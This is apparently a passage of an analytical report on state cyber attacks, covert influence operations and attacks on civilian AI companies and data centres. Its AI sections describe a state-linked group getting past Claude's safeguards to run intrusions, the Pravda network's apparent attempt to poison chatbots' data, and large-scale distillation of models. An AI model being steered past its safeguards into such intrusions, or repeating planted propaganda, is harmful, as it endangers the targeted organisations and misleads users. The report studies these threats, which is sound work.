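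Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019), in *Invisible Digital Front*, studied whether hacking affects battles. They presented the paper as the first quantitative analysis of cyber attacks and physical violence during a war. They mainly studied the conflict in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2016, collecting records of more than 1,800 cyber attacks and more than 26,000 acts of violence by the two sides. They compared the timing of the two to see whether changes in hacking came before or after changes in the fighting. They repeated the analysis for Syria's civil war.

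Hacking had little or no effect on the fighting in Ukraine, and hackers on both sides had trouble responding to events on the battlefield. In Syria, too, the timing of cyber attacks was unrelated to the violence on the ground. Kostyuk and Zhukov concluded that cyber attacks were not yet effective at forcing an enemy to change its behaviour in war.

This is useful evidence that hackers weren't working closely with soldiers. It's much weaker evidence about civilians, because the study measured fighting, not the harm that hacking did to people. The 2015 blackout fell within the study period, but if it cut power to 230,000 people without changing any artillery unit's plans, the study would correctly show no effect on the battle. Much of the hacking also consisted of taking websites offline and spreading propaganda, so the many small attacks could hide the effect of a few serious ones.

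The study also couldn't count attacks that a state decided against or was saving for later, so a hacker who spent the whole war inside a power company's network without attacking wouldn't appear in the data. And the result comes from a fairly limited war, before the 2022 invasion. *Invisible Digital Front* therefore gives a commander reason to doubt that a blackout will win a battle, but the manager of a power company can't use it to judge whether to expect one.

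### Three reasons the damage may have stayed small

Apart from the one on Kyivstar, these attacks hurt relatively few people, and only briefly. One explanation is that fear of retaliation deters governments from doing more damage. Another is that damaging a utility through its computers is technically hard. A third is that states are saving their best access to utility networks for a war. The explanation can differ by country.

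Deterrence fits China's behaviour in American utilities, and it may explain why Russia has never openly tried to black out an American city. It explains the attack on Poland less well, because the hackers there destroyed what they could reach, in winter, in a country protected by NATO. A defender of deterrence can reply that Russia chose an operation it could deny, and that the sanctions came more than six months later. In that case, the threat of a response limited how Russia attacked but did not prevent the attack.

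Deterrence is harder to apply to Iran. Once American bombs were falling, Iran had less to lose, and its hackers did attack American utilities, but the harm was still small. Iran may have held back for fear of something worse, since Trump had threatened to bomb its power plants. However, Combs (2026), in *Iran's cyber attack strategy is 'perfect weapon' against US*, quotes a security adviser at the American company BeyondTrust who found the attacks unsophisticated and thought they succeeded mainly because of weak passwords and old or needlessly exposed equipment. This suggests that the harm was small more because Iran's hackers lacked skill than because Iran chose to hold back.

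Technical difficulty explains the largest share of the cases. In Poland, when the hackers' automated attack on the wind and solar farms failed against one device, it stopped within that section of the network. At the smaller heat plant, they used the wrong method to try to reach some of the motor controls, probably because they hadn't studied the equipment properly. The 2016 attack on Kyiv contained mistakes too. Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control would lead us to expect such errors. Utilities also have defences that don't depend on computers, such as a full water tower or a technician who can turn a valve.

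But difficulty didn't protect Kyivstar. A phone company's core is largely software, and once the hackers had erased it, nobody could drive out and switch the network back on by hand. Difficulty may therefore protect water and power better than it protects telephones. That protection also weakens when a utility replaces its last manual controls, or when hackers get better tools for learning how a plant works. CERT Polska thought that a language model had probably written much of one data-wiping program used in the Polish attacks. This is weak evidence that hackers have better tools, because writing such a program is one of the easier parts of an attack.

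The explanation that attackers are saving access for a war fits Volt Typhoon best, since it returned for years to networks that it never disrupted. Russia's record supports this explanation less. Intruders were gathering information in the large Polish heat plant as early as the spring of 2025, and the plant was attacked in December. CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that the same group did both. If it did, it used up its access on an attack that failed, which a state saving its best footholds for a war with NATO would be unlikely to do unless it had plenty of others.

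The 2022 invasion is another problem for this explanation. Russia had years to prepare in Ukraine, but its hackers did not cut off the country's electricity in the first days. Bateman thinks the large wave of data-wiping attacks at the start may have added to the chaos, and that an attack on the satellite company Viasat's modems may have hampered Ukrainian communications near the front. But Russia's leaders expected a quick victory, and an army that plans to occupy a country has some reason to leave its power on. China would not have that reason to spare American utilities.

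The three explanations predict different things about a future crisis. Suppose that a state normally makes 10 serious attempts a year, one in ten succeeds and each success cuts off 200,000 people, so that 200,000 people a year lose service. (All these figures are invented.)

- **Deterrence:** the attempts multiply once the state no longer fears the response. With 100 attempts and the same success rate, two million people would lose service over the year.
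- **Technical difficulty:** the state is already doing about as much as it can. A war might bring more attempts, but most would fail, and the successful ones would be short, as in Minnesota.
- **Saving access:** the worst damage comes at the start. If the state used 50 prepared footholds on the first day and half of them worked, five million people would lose service at once. The number would then fall as the victims found the intruders.

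In the first week, a sudden burst of outages at companies with no recent sign of an intruder would therefore support the third explanation, while a slow rise in clumsy attacks on exposed equipment would count against it. The Iranian campaign looked more like the slow rise. It began no later than about a month into the war, grew over several months and targeted whatever was connected to the internet.

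However, Iran's record is a poor guide to a war with China, because nobody has shown that Iran had years of hidden access to use. The explanation that states are saving their access for a war can't be properly tested until a state with that kind of access goes to war. Until then, an American utility that finds Volt Typhoon in its network would be unwise to take comfort from the small scale of the attacks so far.

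## State influence operations and platform moderation

A government's covert social media campaign, unlike the break-ins at power, water and phone companies, has to get past AI to reach anyone, because platforms use machine-learning models to find fake accounts and banned posts.

### How moderation works

The large platforms follow roughly the same steps. When someone opens an account, software compares the sign-up with those of accounts the platform has already removed, and blocks or deletes the account if it looks machine-made. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimated that fakes still made up about 5 percent of Facebook's daily users in the fourth quarter.

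Software then checks the surviving accounts for groups that act alike. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri and colleagues link accounts that post at the same moments, use the same passages of speech or share the same material, then remove links until only dense clusters remain. Fan clubs also post together, so a cluster is a reason to investigate but is not proof by itself.

Platforms also check the posts themselves. A classifier, a program trained on posts that people have already judged, scores how likely each new post is to break a rule. The platform typically removes posts with very high scores automatically, sends doubtful ones to a human reviewer and leaves the rest up unless users complain. The reviewers' decisions can help train the next version of the classifier. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, TikTok removed more than 9,300 items for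 breaking its rules on elections, misinformation and AI-made material. According to Moldova Live's *TikTok in Moldova takes stock*, TikTok caught 91 percent of them before any user reported them.

Users can usually appeal when a platform removes their post or account. EU law requires all but the smallest platforms to offer appeals, and bars them from deciding those appeals by software alone.

Appeals matter because mistakes are common. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten of the company's removals was an error, though that came to fewer than one in a thousand of all posts. Even a good detector makes many mistakes when most users are genuine. Suppose a platform has a billion accounts, 5 percent of them fake, and its software catches 99 percent of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the real ones. It would flag 49.5 million fakes and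 9.5 million real people, so about one in six of the flagged accounts would be genuine. (These figures are invented.)

Stricter moderation catches more fake accounts but also silences more genuine users. A state can exploit either kind of error, by making its own accounts look genuine or by making a critic's account appear to break the rules.

### Disguised accounts

A covert campaign needs accounts that look like local people and don't look connected to one another. Operators now use AI for part of this work. Every influence network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI, from profile photos to invented people with matching videos and biographies. The European Union's diplomatic service found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents of foreign manipulation it recorded in 2025, up from 41 a year earlier (EEAS, 2026). In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), a covert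 campaign from China against new American data centres used ChatGPT to write code for managing accounts on several platforms.

Meta says it still finds such networks through their behaviour and technical traces. This is plausible, because a better profile photo doesn't hide that the same few people are running forty accounts. But Meta is judging its own defences, and it can't count the networks it has missed.

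### Mass false reports

Meta defines mass reporting as a coordinated effort to abuse its complaint system to get accounts or posts wrongly taken down, typically to silence people. In 2021 it removed a network in Vietnam whose members had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against critics of the government. In 2022 it removed about 200 accounts in Russia that had reported people in Ukraine and Russia for invented offences. The choice of victims suggests a political purpose, but it doesn't show that either government ordered the reporting.

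The evidence of state involvement is better for China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The user claimed that operators had filed thousands of complaints against Hui Bo, a government critic with about 11,000 followers on X, and created dozens of accounts imitating his. OpenAI's investigators found in November 2025 that X had restricted Hui's account and that imitations came up in searches for his name. They couldn't confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction.

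The same user also said that operators had forged documents from an American county court and submitted them to a platform to try to get an account or post taken down. A Chinese security official said that the operators had not followed through on the attempt but that it showed potential.

A platform needs complaints to find what its software has missed, so it can't ignore them. It can give less weight to people whose earlier complaints were unfounded. This should stop a crude campaign of false complaints, but operators paid by a government have time to build up a clean record first.

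### Doppelgänger

Meta first reported in 2022 on Doppelgänger, an operation known for its copies of real websites. Meta calls it Russia's most persistent covert influence campaign and attributes it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. The US Justice Department tied the operation's early infrastructure to that company, to another called Structura, and to ANO Dialog, an organisation the Moscow city government founded in 2019.

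By late 2024 the operators had largely stopped trying to build an audience. They bought large numbers of crude advertisements, mostly aimed at Germany, France and Israel, and Meta says its systems usually blocked these before anyone saw them. In late January 2026 the advertisements stopped for more than a month. They resumed in March with the same methods but a new target, Hungary, shortly before its election. By late May the operators were targeting France and Germany again, but not Israel.

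Meanwhile, the same organisations started smaller campaigns with different methods. ANO Dialog and a Russian public relations firm, for instance, ran opinion polls with leading questions and advertised the results as reliable statistics. The table gives Meta's figures for these campaigns and for other Russian networks it removed, mainly in the first half of 2026.

| Network | Accounts, pages and groups removed | Followers | Spending on ads |
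|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelgänger offshoot: fake news brands for the EU and Ukraine | 21 | 1,300 | Not given |
| Doppelgänger offshoot: Armenian election | 51 | 9,600 on Facebook, 10,400 on Instagram | Not given |
| Doppelgänger offshoot: slanted polls in Moldova, the United States and elsewhere | 144 | 8,000 on Facebook, 900 on Instagram | Not given |
| Freelancers, probably working for Russians: France and French-speaking Africa | 38 | 184,200 on Facebook, 5,400 on Instagram | $21,400 |
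| Fake think tank: mainly France | 24 | 200 on Facebook, 200 on Instagram | $6,400 |
| Fake news pages: Hungarian election | 10 | 15,200 | $1,400 |
| Russians, some with suspected ties to the former Internet Research Agency: Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 41 | 64,600 | $27,600 |

The fake think tank, the "International Burke Institute", spent about $16 on ads per follower, while the Hungarian pages spent about 9 cents. This comparison is rough because ads also reach people who never follow a page, and some followers may be fake. OpenAI had tipped off Meta about the institute. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute and describes them in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

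Advertising is probably the smaller part of the cost, since operators also have to pay staff. One user linked to the pro-Russian Rybar network asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for interference in Africa. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, which would fall at OC3 on RAND's scale for hacking, the level of a well-known criminal gang. But the figure comes from a sales pitch, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out the plans on the ground.

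### Spamouflage

In August 2023 Meta linked the Chinese operation Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement and called it the largest covert influence operation it had ever disrupted. The operation had fake accounts on more than 50 sites, according to WQCS's *Meta says Chinese, Russian influence operations are among the biggest* (2023). Meta removed about 9,000 accounts, and TikTok then removed another 284, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok takes down another 284 accounts linked to Spamouflage campaign*.

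The operation continued after the removals. OpenAI connected the status reports on "cyber special operations" to a website it had already tied to Spamouflage in 2024. One report claimed that 300 operators were at work in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere in China.

Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists a Chinese network, without calling it Spamouflage, that posted videos about China and American foreign affairs. Google closed 1,763 of the network's YouTube channels in April, 5,090 in May and 2,320 in June, a total of 9,173. In January it had closed 147 other channels linked to China (*Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026*, 2026). Google already had an "ongoing investigation" of Chinese channels in 2020, when it closed 299 that mostly carried spam about subjects such as music and entertainment (Huntley, *TAG Bulletin*, 2020). If those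 channels belonged to the same network, its operators have been replacing channels for six years.

The number of channels a platform removes is a poor guide to the size of the threat. YouTube closed about 23,000 propaganda channels in the first quarter of 2025 and just under 11,000 in the second, according to Fox Business' *YouTube has taken down approximately 34k channels marked as foreign propaganda campaigns* (2025). The operators may have made fewer channels, or Google may have found fewer of them. A channel with no viewers also counts as much as one with a million.

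### How many people these operations reach

Researchers usually measure reach by followers, views, or shares and comments. By all three measures, most state operations seem to reach few people. According to one of the Chinese status reports, a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3 percent) drew more than 300 shares or comments. Officials reporting to their superiors have a reason to exaggerate their effort, so the headcounts may be inflated, but they have no obvious reason to understate their results.

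The user's reports also covered a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and the operators apparently went ahead without it. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operators' accounts within days. The campaign videos OpenAI found on YouTube had fewer than ten views each, and the memes it found on the art site Pixiv had at most 108.

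A few operations do better, usually because they use an existing audience. OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single request by a user linked to Rybar. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The same model wrote both in one batch, so the number of followers probably explains the difference in views.

Another Russian operation had one Facebook page with about 3,000 followers, but it placed articles by an apparently invented academic on African news sites. OpenAI rated it higher than the Rybar network on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and gives extra weight to material that spreads across communities or platforms and into the mainstream press.

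Whether an influence operation changes minds is much harder to measure than how many people see it. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes at least 25 accounts that urged people to protest against the government on 25 March 2026. No protests took place that day. This is among the clearest failures in the public record, although nobody can say whether the videos left a few people angrier. Effects on people may also be the wrong measure for some campaigns, since EEAS suspects one Russian network of flooding the web with text to influence chatbots.

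### Whether this is military pressure

Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, wrote in her foreword to the EEAS assessment that today's wars are fought "with lies and algorithms too". Her service has a mandate to counter foreign manipulation, so it has some stake in comparing manipulation to war, but there are good reasons to take the comparison seriously.

The best argument that state-backed attackers erase the difference between civilian and military adversaries is that they keep coming back. If war is special because the enemy continuously studies the defence, Doppelgänger's operators have done something similar for four years, changing countries, brands and methods as Meta blocked them. They also get quicker feedback than most armies, because they can see within hours whether a post has survived. An army rarely gets to test its decoys against the enemy's real sensors thousands of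 times in peacetime.

State funding helps to explain the persistence. A contractor can continue as long as the ministry pays, whereas a fraudster whose ads never appear soon runs out of money. But a firm paid by the number of ads it places has little reason to care whether anyone sees them, and Doppelgänger's crude methods since 2024 seem to fit that pattern. Such a firm puts less pressure on a defence than a team that studies each failure and corrects it.

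EEAS reports that Russia's budget for state-controlled media will reach 146.3 billion roubles in 2026, about €1.56 billion and 7 percent more than the year before. That is more than the $1 billion budget of an OC5 hacking operation, but much of it pays for open broadcasting, so it is a poor measure of what Russia spends on getting past moderation.

Critics of the comparison point to the small audiences. Small audiences are better evidence of limited harm than of limited pressure on platforms, since Doppelgänger's ads may have failed to reach people because Meta put a lot of work into stopping them.

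The objection that most abuse is commercial is stronger. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025. In its August 2026 assessment, Meta described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use. The twelve influence networks for which the same assessment gives removal counts had fewer than 1,900 accounts, pages and groups in total, and 1,263 of those belonged to an Israeli operation that probably worked for several clients. That total excludes Doppelgänger's main campaign, for which Meta gives no count. Even so, the people who build Facebook's classifiers must spend most of their effort on criminals.

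But states buy fake accounts from the same market as other customers. Some of the accounts behind the French and African network seem to have come from account farms, businesses that create and sell fake profiles. *Social Media Manipulation*, from NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, describes a test in which researchers bought fake comments on advertisements. Instagram let through more than three times the number they expected, X about 25 percent and YouTube about 21 percent, while none got through on TikTok. Anyone with a little money could have placed the same order. A platform that shuts down account farms therefore also protects itself against some state operations, and a defender looking at one fake account often can't tell whether a state bought it.

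Propaganda and drone attacks differ most in their consequences. If a filter misses 1 percent of 50,000 propaganda posts, 500 get through. If those did as well as the Chinese unit's posts, one or two would draw a noticeable response. An air-defence system that misses 1 percent of 500 drones lets five through, and each may kill people. (The miss rates and the number of drones are invented.) A platform can also undo part of the damage by removing a post the next day, but an air-defence system can do nothing about a drone that has already hit a building.

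But averages don't show the cases where one error does serious harm. If a platform wrongly removes a dissident's account, the dissident may lose their only means of reaching an audience. The Chinese status reports claim that some targets gave up altogether. Campaigns also matter more at certain times, such as in the days before a close election or after an attack, when a false evacuation order could put people in danger.

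State influence operations are about as persistent as a military opponent, but the public evidence suggests they are usually less skilled, and they typically do far less harm. Only the platforms have the records to show whether Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, gets around a new defence any faster than a gift-card fraud ring does. If it doesn't, state backing adds little to the pressure on moderation beyond the operators' willingness to keep going at a loss.

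### Who still tracks foreign operations

Since 2025 the US government has closed much of its own operation for countering foreign influence campaigns. In February that year the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In April the State Department closed the office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center, which used to track foreign propaganda. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the office had helped to censor Americans. In August the director of national intelligence announced that she would move the remaining work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center into other offices.

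Europe has moved the other way. In 2025 the European External Action Service opened a hub meant to turn its analysis into faster responses, but its monitoring is still incomplete. About 88 percent of the material it recorded that year came from X, partly because X's data were easier to get than other platforms' data. It could attribute only 35 percent of its incidents, 29 percent to Russia and 6 percent to China.

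Platforms now publish less about influence operations, or publish less consistently. Meta issued threat reports every quarter until May 2025 and now issues them about twice a year. NATO StratCom COE found reporting across the platforms inconsistent and singled out TikTok for its detail. TikTok announced, for example, that it had removed five networks with at least 7,593 accounts aimed at Moldova in August and September 2025, according to Radio Moldova (2025). Google still publishes its list every quarter, but gives little more than the number of channels, the language and a one-line description of the content.

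Companies and independent researchers now give each other many of their leads. Google credits the Digital Forensic Research Lab for tips about pro-Russian sites in Bulgaria and Romania, and Meta credits it for a tip about Hungary. Sharing leads works for finding accounts and websites, but it is less useful for finding out who paid. That may take bank records, intercepted messages or a court order, which only governments have. For example, the companies would struggle to do the Justice Department's work on Doppelgänger alone.

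It is hard to tell how much the cuts have affected detection. Meta counted one network aimed at the European Economic Area in the second half of 2025. At least seven networks in its next assessment, which mostly covers the first half of 2026, had targets there. The increase could mean that there were more operations, that Meta looked harder, or that it counted differently. Meta doesn't publish how many investigators it has.

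## State attacks on civilian AI models and data centres

Government operators who try to get posts past a platform's filter are working against civilian AI. People often cite break-ins at power, water and phone companies as evidence that states attack civilian AI more generally, but the break-ins support that claim only if the companies run important AI and the intruders targeted it.

In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber agency and several allied agencies published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology. The main uses they describe are predictive models near the machinery, which monitor sensor readings for signs that a pump is about to fail, and language models in the offices, which help staff with paperwork and planning. The agencies advise operators to keep a person responsible for important decisions and to make sure the plant can run without the AI. They are especially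 wary of letting language models make safety decisions.

The agencies describe uses and risks but don't count how many utilities run such systems. A rural water district probably has very little AI, while a national phone company may have a lot.

No public account shows that Volt Typhoon, Sandworm or the hackers who attacked the Polish and Minnesotan utilities were targeting AI. The closest case is Voltzite, which copied alarm data and configuration files from pipeline operators. Someone could use that material to mislead a model that reads the same sensors, but it would be simpler to use it to stop the pipeline. An intruder who can already open a breaker has little need to mislead the program that monitors it. That would change if utilities let AI run equipment with nobody checking, because intruders could then control the equipment by misleading the AI.

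The utility cases provide almost no evidence about civilian AI. Better evidence comes from the companies that build AI models and the data centres that house them.

### Copying models through their answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. AI companies do it routinely to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission.

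The NSA, CISA and FBI describe six such campaigns in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), released on 8 September, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word) over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say that because the American companies don't sell to China, the Chinese firms bought access through resellers and spread their requests over many providers, so that no single provider saw a whole campaign.

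Alibaba sought help with software engineering and customer service, while Moonshot took answers from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to train its own model, Kimi K3.

The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, not a supplement to it. This is harder to judge from the figures they give. DeepSeek says it used 14.8 trillion tokens for the first stage of training its V3 model. A hypothetical 10 billion extracted tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. But the later stages, in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions, use far less text, so a few billion tokens of good examples could matter a lot there.

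The dates in the DeepSeek section don't fit together either. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error is still a reason to treat the details with caution, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the general accusation, which the American companies also make.

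Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One reseller's network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with those of unrelated customers. This is close to the worst case simulated by Schwarzer and colleagues, in which 400 coordinated accounts hid among ordinary traffic. They presented such opponents as NATO's problem, but a civilian company has already faced 50 times as many accounts, so military opponents are not the only ones that use coordination and disguise.

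Whether the opponent was a state is less clear. The agencies write that the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". But a government can know about a campaign without funding or directing it, so awareness alone doesn't make these companies state-backed attackers. In Healey's scheme, the campaigns would probably count as attacks that a state ignores rather than encourages or supports.

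Without evidence that a Chinese ministry chose the models to copy or paid for the accounts, these are best described as commercial campaigns that the government tolerated. Such evidence would make the companies state-backed. One can argue that a large Chinese company is never fully independent, because China's intelligence law obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work and Beijing has made AI a national priority. But the government's power to give such an order is not evidence that it gave one. The companies also had a commercial reason to act, since the agencies say that distillation makes development faster and cheaper.

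The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, so that the copied material is less useful. An army does much the same when it feeds a spy false plans. But a company has paying customers, and any it wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing why.

### Espionage with Claude

The state link is stronger in a case that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic judged with high confidence that a group it calls GTG-1002 was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group got past Claude's safeguards and used the model, through Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent about ten days investigating and banned the accounts.

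Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. If that share reflects working time, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude's findings sometimes included passwords that didn't work or supposed secrets that were already public, so people had to check them.

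Anthropic is the only public source for most of this. Some security researchers complained that the company hadn't published the technical traces that would let others recognise the group. Anthropic also benefits from showing that it catches such attackers, although admitting that a state used its product for spying is bad publicity.

GTG-1002 was mainly an attack on the 30 organisations, with Claude as the tool. But the group first had to defeat Claude's safeguards, and to that extent it also attacked a civilian AI system. Anthropic's safety staff therefore faced a state-backed opponent. Unlike in a break-in, the group needed only accounts, and Anthropic could see everything it typed, while a water company rarely gets such a clear view of an intruder.

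### The Pravda network

A state might also try to change what a model says by changing the text it learns from or searches. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect the content is meant for machines. French government investigators traced the sites to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea, but it has not been publicly established who ordered or paid for the work.

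In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 percent of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to the network's articles.

Later tests found much less. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok for a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Only 5 percent of the 416 answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent mentioned the network, often to warn that it was unreliable. Most of the mentions came in answers about obscure subjects that few other sources covered.

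Part of the gap comes from how the questions were worded. NewsGuard asked some neutrally, but others assumed the false claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article based on it. Such prompts show what a determined user can get, and they raise the average. The academic test is the better guide to what an ordinary person would see, though it covered fewer chatbots.

Neither test shows that anyone poisoned a model's training. A chatbot that searches the web can cite a Pravda page it has just found, and blocking the site would prevent that. To show poisoning, researchers would have to switch off web search and compare a model trained on the network's articles with one trained without them. Only the companies that build the large models can do this for their own models. On present evidence, the Pravda network is plausibly an attempt to influence civilian AI, but its effects are small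 and its link to the Russian government is unproven.

### Stolen weights

Distillation produces an imitation of a model, whereas a thief who copies the weights has the model itself. RAND developed its scale of attackers out of concern about this kind of theft. But no AI company or government is known to have confirmed that a foreign state stole a leading model's weights.

The confirmed cases are less serious. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read discussions of its technology. The company believed the hacker was a private individual, and according to the press reports that revealed the breach, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. That same year someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer,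 of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages of trade secrets about the chips and supercomputers that train AI, not about a finished model.

The Ding case comes closest to state theft, because economic espionage under American law requires the thief to intend or know that the theft would benefit a foreign government, though that government need not have asked for it.

The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft of model weights has happened, because a victim might not notice a theft or announce it. Specialists told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company might not find out for years. The lack of a confirmed case is still a good reason not to list weight theft among the things states have done to civilian AI.

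### Drones over Amazon's data centres

In the most violent case, which involved no hacking, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Another drone fell near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*, Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence institute RUSI, calls the strikes the first use of physical force against the public cloud, the computing that companies like Amazon rent out.

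The outages spread to banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region, according to Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). More strikes followed. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a republished CNN article, reports that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres by early August, including an Iranian one that American forces hit. The table covers only Amazon's sites.

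| Date (2026) | Site and weapon | Evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two sites in the UAE, hit directly by drones | Amazon's own statement | By September Amazon couldn't restore one of its three UAE zones and was still working on the others |
| Early March | One site in Bahrain, damaged by a drone nearby | Amazon's own statement | Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions |
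| April | A second site in Bahrain | Amazon's later updates | All of Amazon's Bahrain region became unavailable |
| 21 July | Bahrain again, reportedly with cruise missiles | Iran's claim, and satellite images cited by CNN | The region was already offline |

(CNN dates the first attack on Bahrain to 30 April, but Amazon reported damage there on 3 March.)

Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", clusters of data centres far enough apart that one can fail while the rest keep running. This design works well against accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three at once is one in a million. But an enemy with enough drones can choose to hit all three, so the failures are no longer independent and the calculation doesn't apply. Amazon acknowledged in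 September that the damage had gone beyond what its multi-zone services were built to withstand, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

Most of Amazon's customers had moved out of Bahrain before the April attack. Those that stayed and had no copies elsewhere may have lost their data for good, because Amazon said it had tried every option for recovering it. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Amazon was still replacing damaged equipment in the UAE. Amazon has promised more news about Bahrain in early 2027. Few of the hacking attacks on utilities did harm that lasted nearly as long.

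These were ordinary cloud data centres, however, and nobody has reported that Iran was trying to destroy a particular AI model or that one was lost. The attacks are direct evidence that a state at war will bomb civilian data centres. They are relevant to AI because AI models run in similar data centres, often owned by the same companies.

### Iran's reasons and Amazon's military customers

Iran said from the start that it was attacking a military target. Kahn reports that Fars, an Iranian news agency, said the strike on Bahrain was meant to identify what data centres do for the enemy's military and intelligence services. If the translation is accurate, Iran wasn't sure what military role they had. Later the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike, including ones owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

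Iran has also given reasons unrelated to what the buildings were used for. It described one attack on Bahrain as retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. It called the July strike an answer to an American attack on an unfinished nuclear power plant, Kamiar (2026) reports in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. CNN sees a broader strategy of countering military strength with economic pain, since Iran also hit refineries and tourist sites.

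American forces did rely on commercial AI in this war, which gives the claim about military use some support. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Maven targeting system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a total of over 13,000 targets in 38 days. Critics blamed reliance on AI for mistaken strikes on civilian buildings, though the White House said every target was a legitimate military one.

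Claude supplied Maven's language functions. An analyst can ask Maven a question in plain English, and the model can look for patterns across thousands of objects that other programs have spotted in drone and satellite images. An unnamed official at the agency that handles the Pentagon's satellite imagery said such models made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from image recognition. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, confirmed the use of advanced AI tools without naming any, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He said people would always make the final decision to shoot.

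At the same time, Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing the terms for military use of Claude. CSIS reports that the company refused to allow "any lawful use" and insisted on keeping its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

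Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Anyone who had corrupted or disabled that vendor's model, Claude, might therefore have disrupted both a bank's software and an army's targeting. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that a civilian AI company has only civilian enemies. But it applies to only a few companies, and a tutoring software firm can't conclude much from it.

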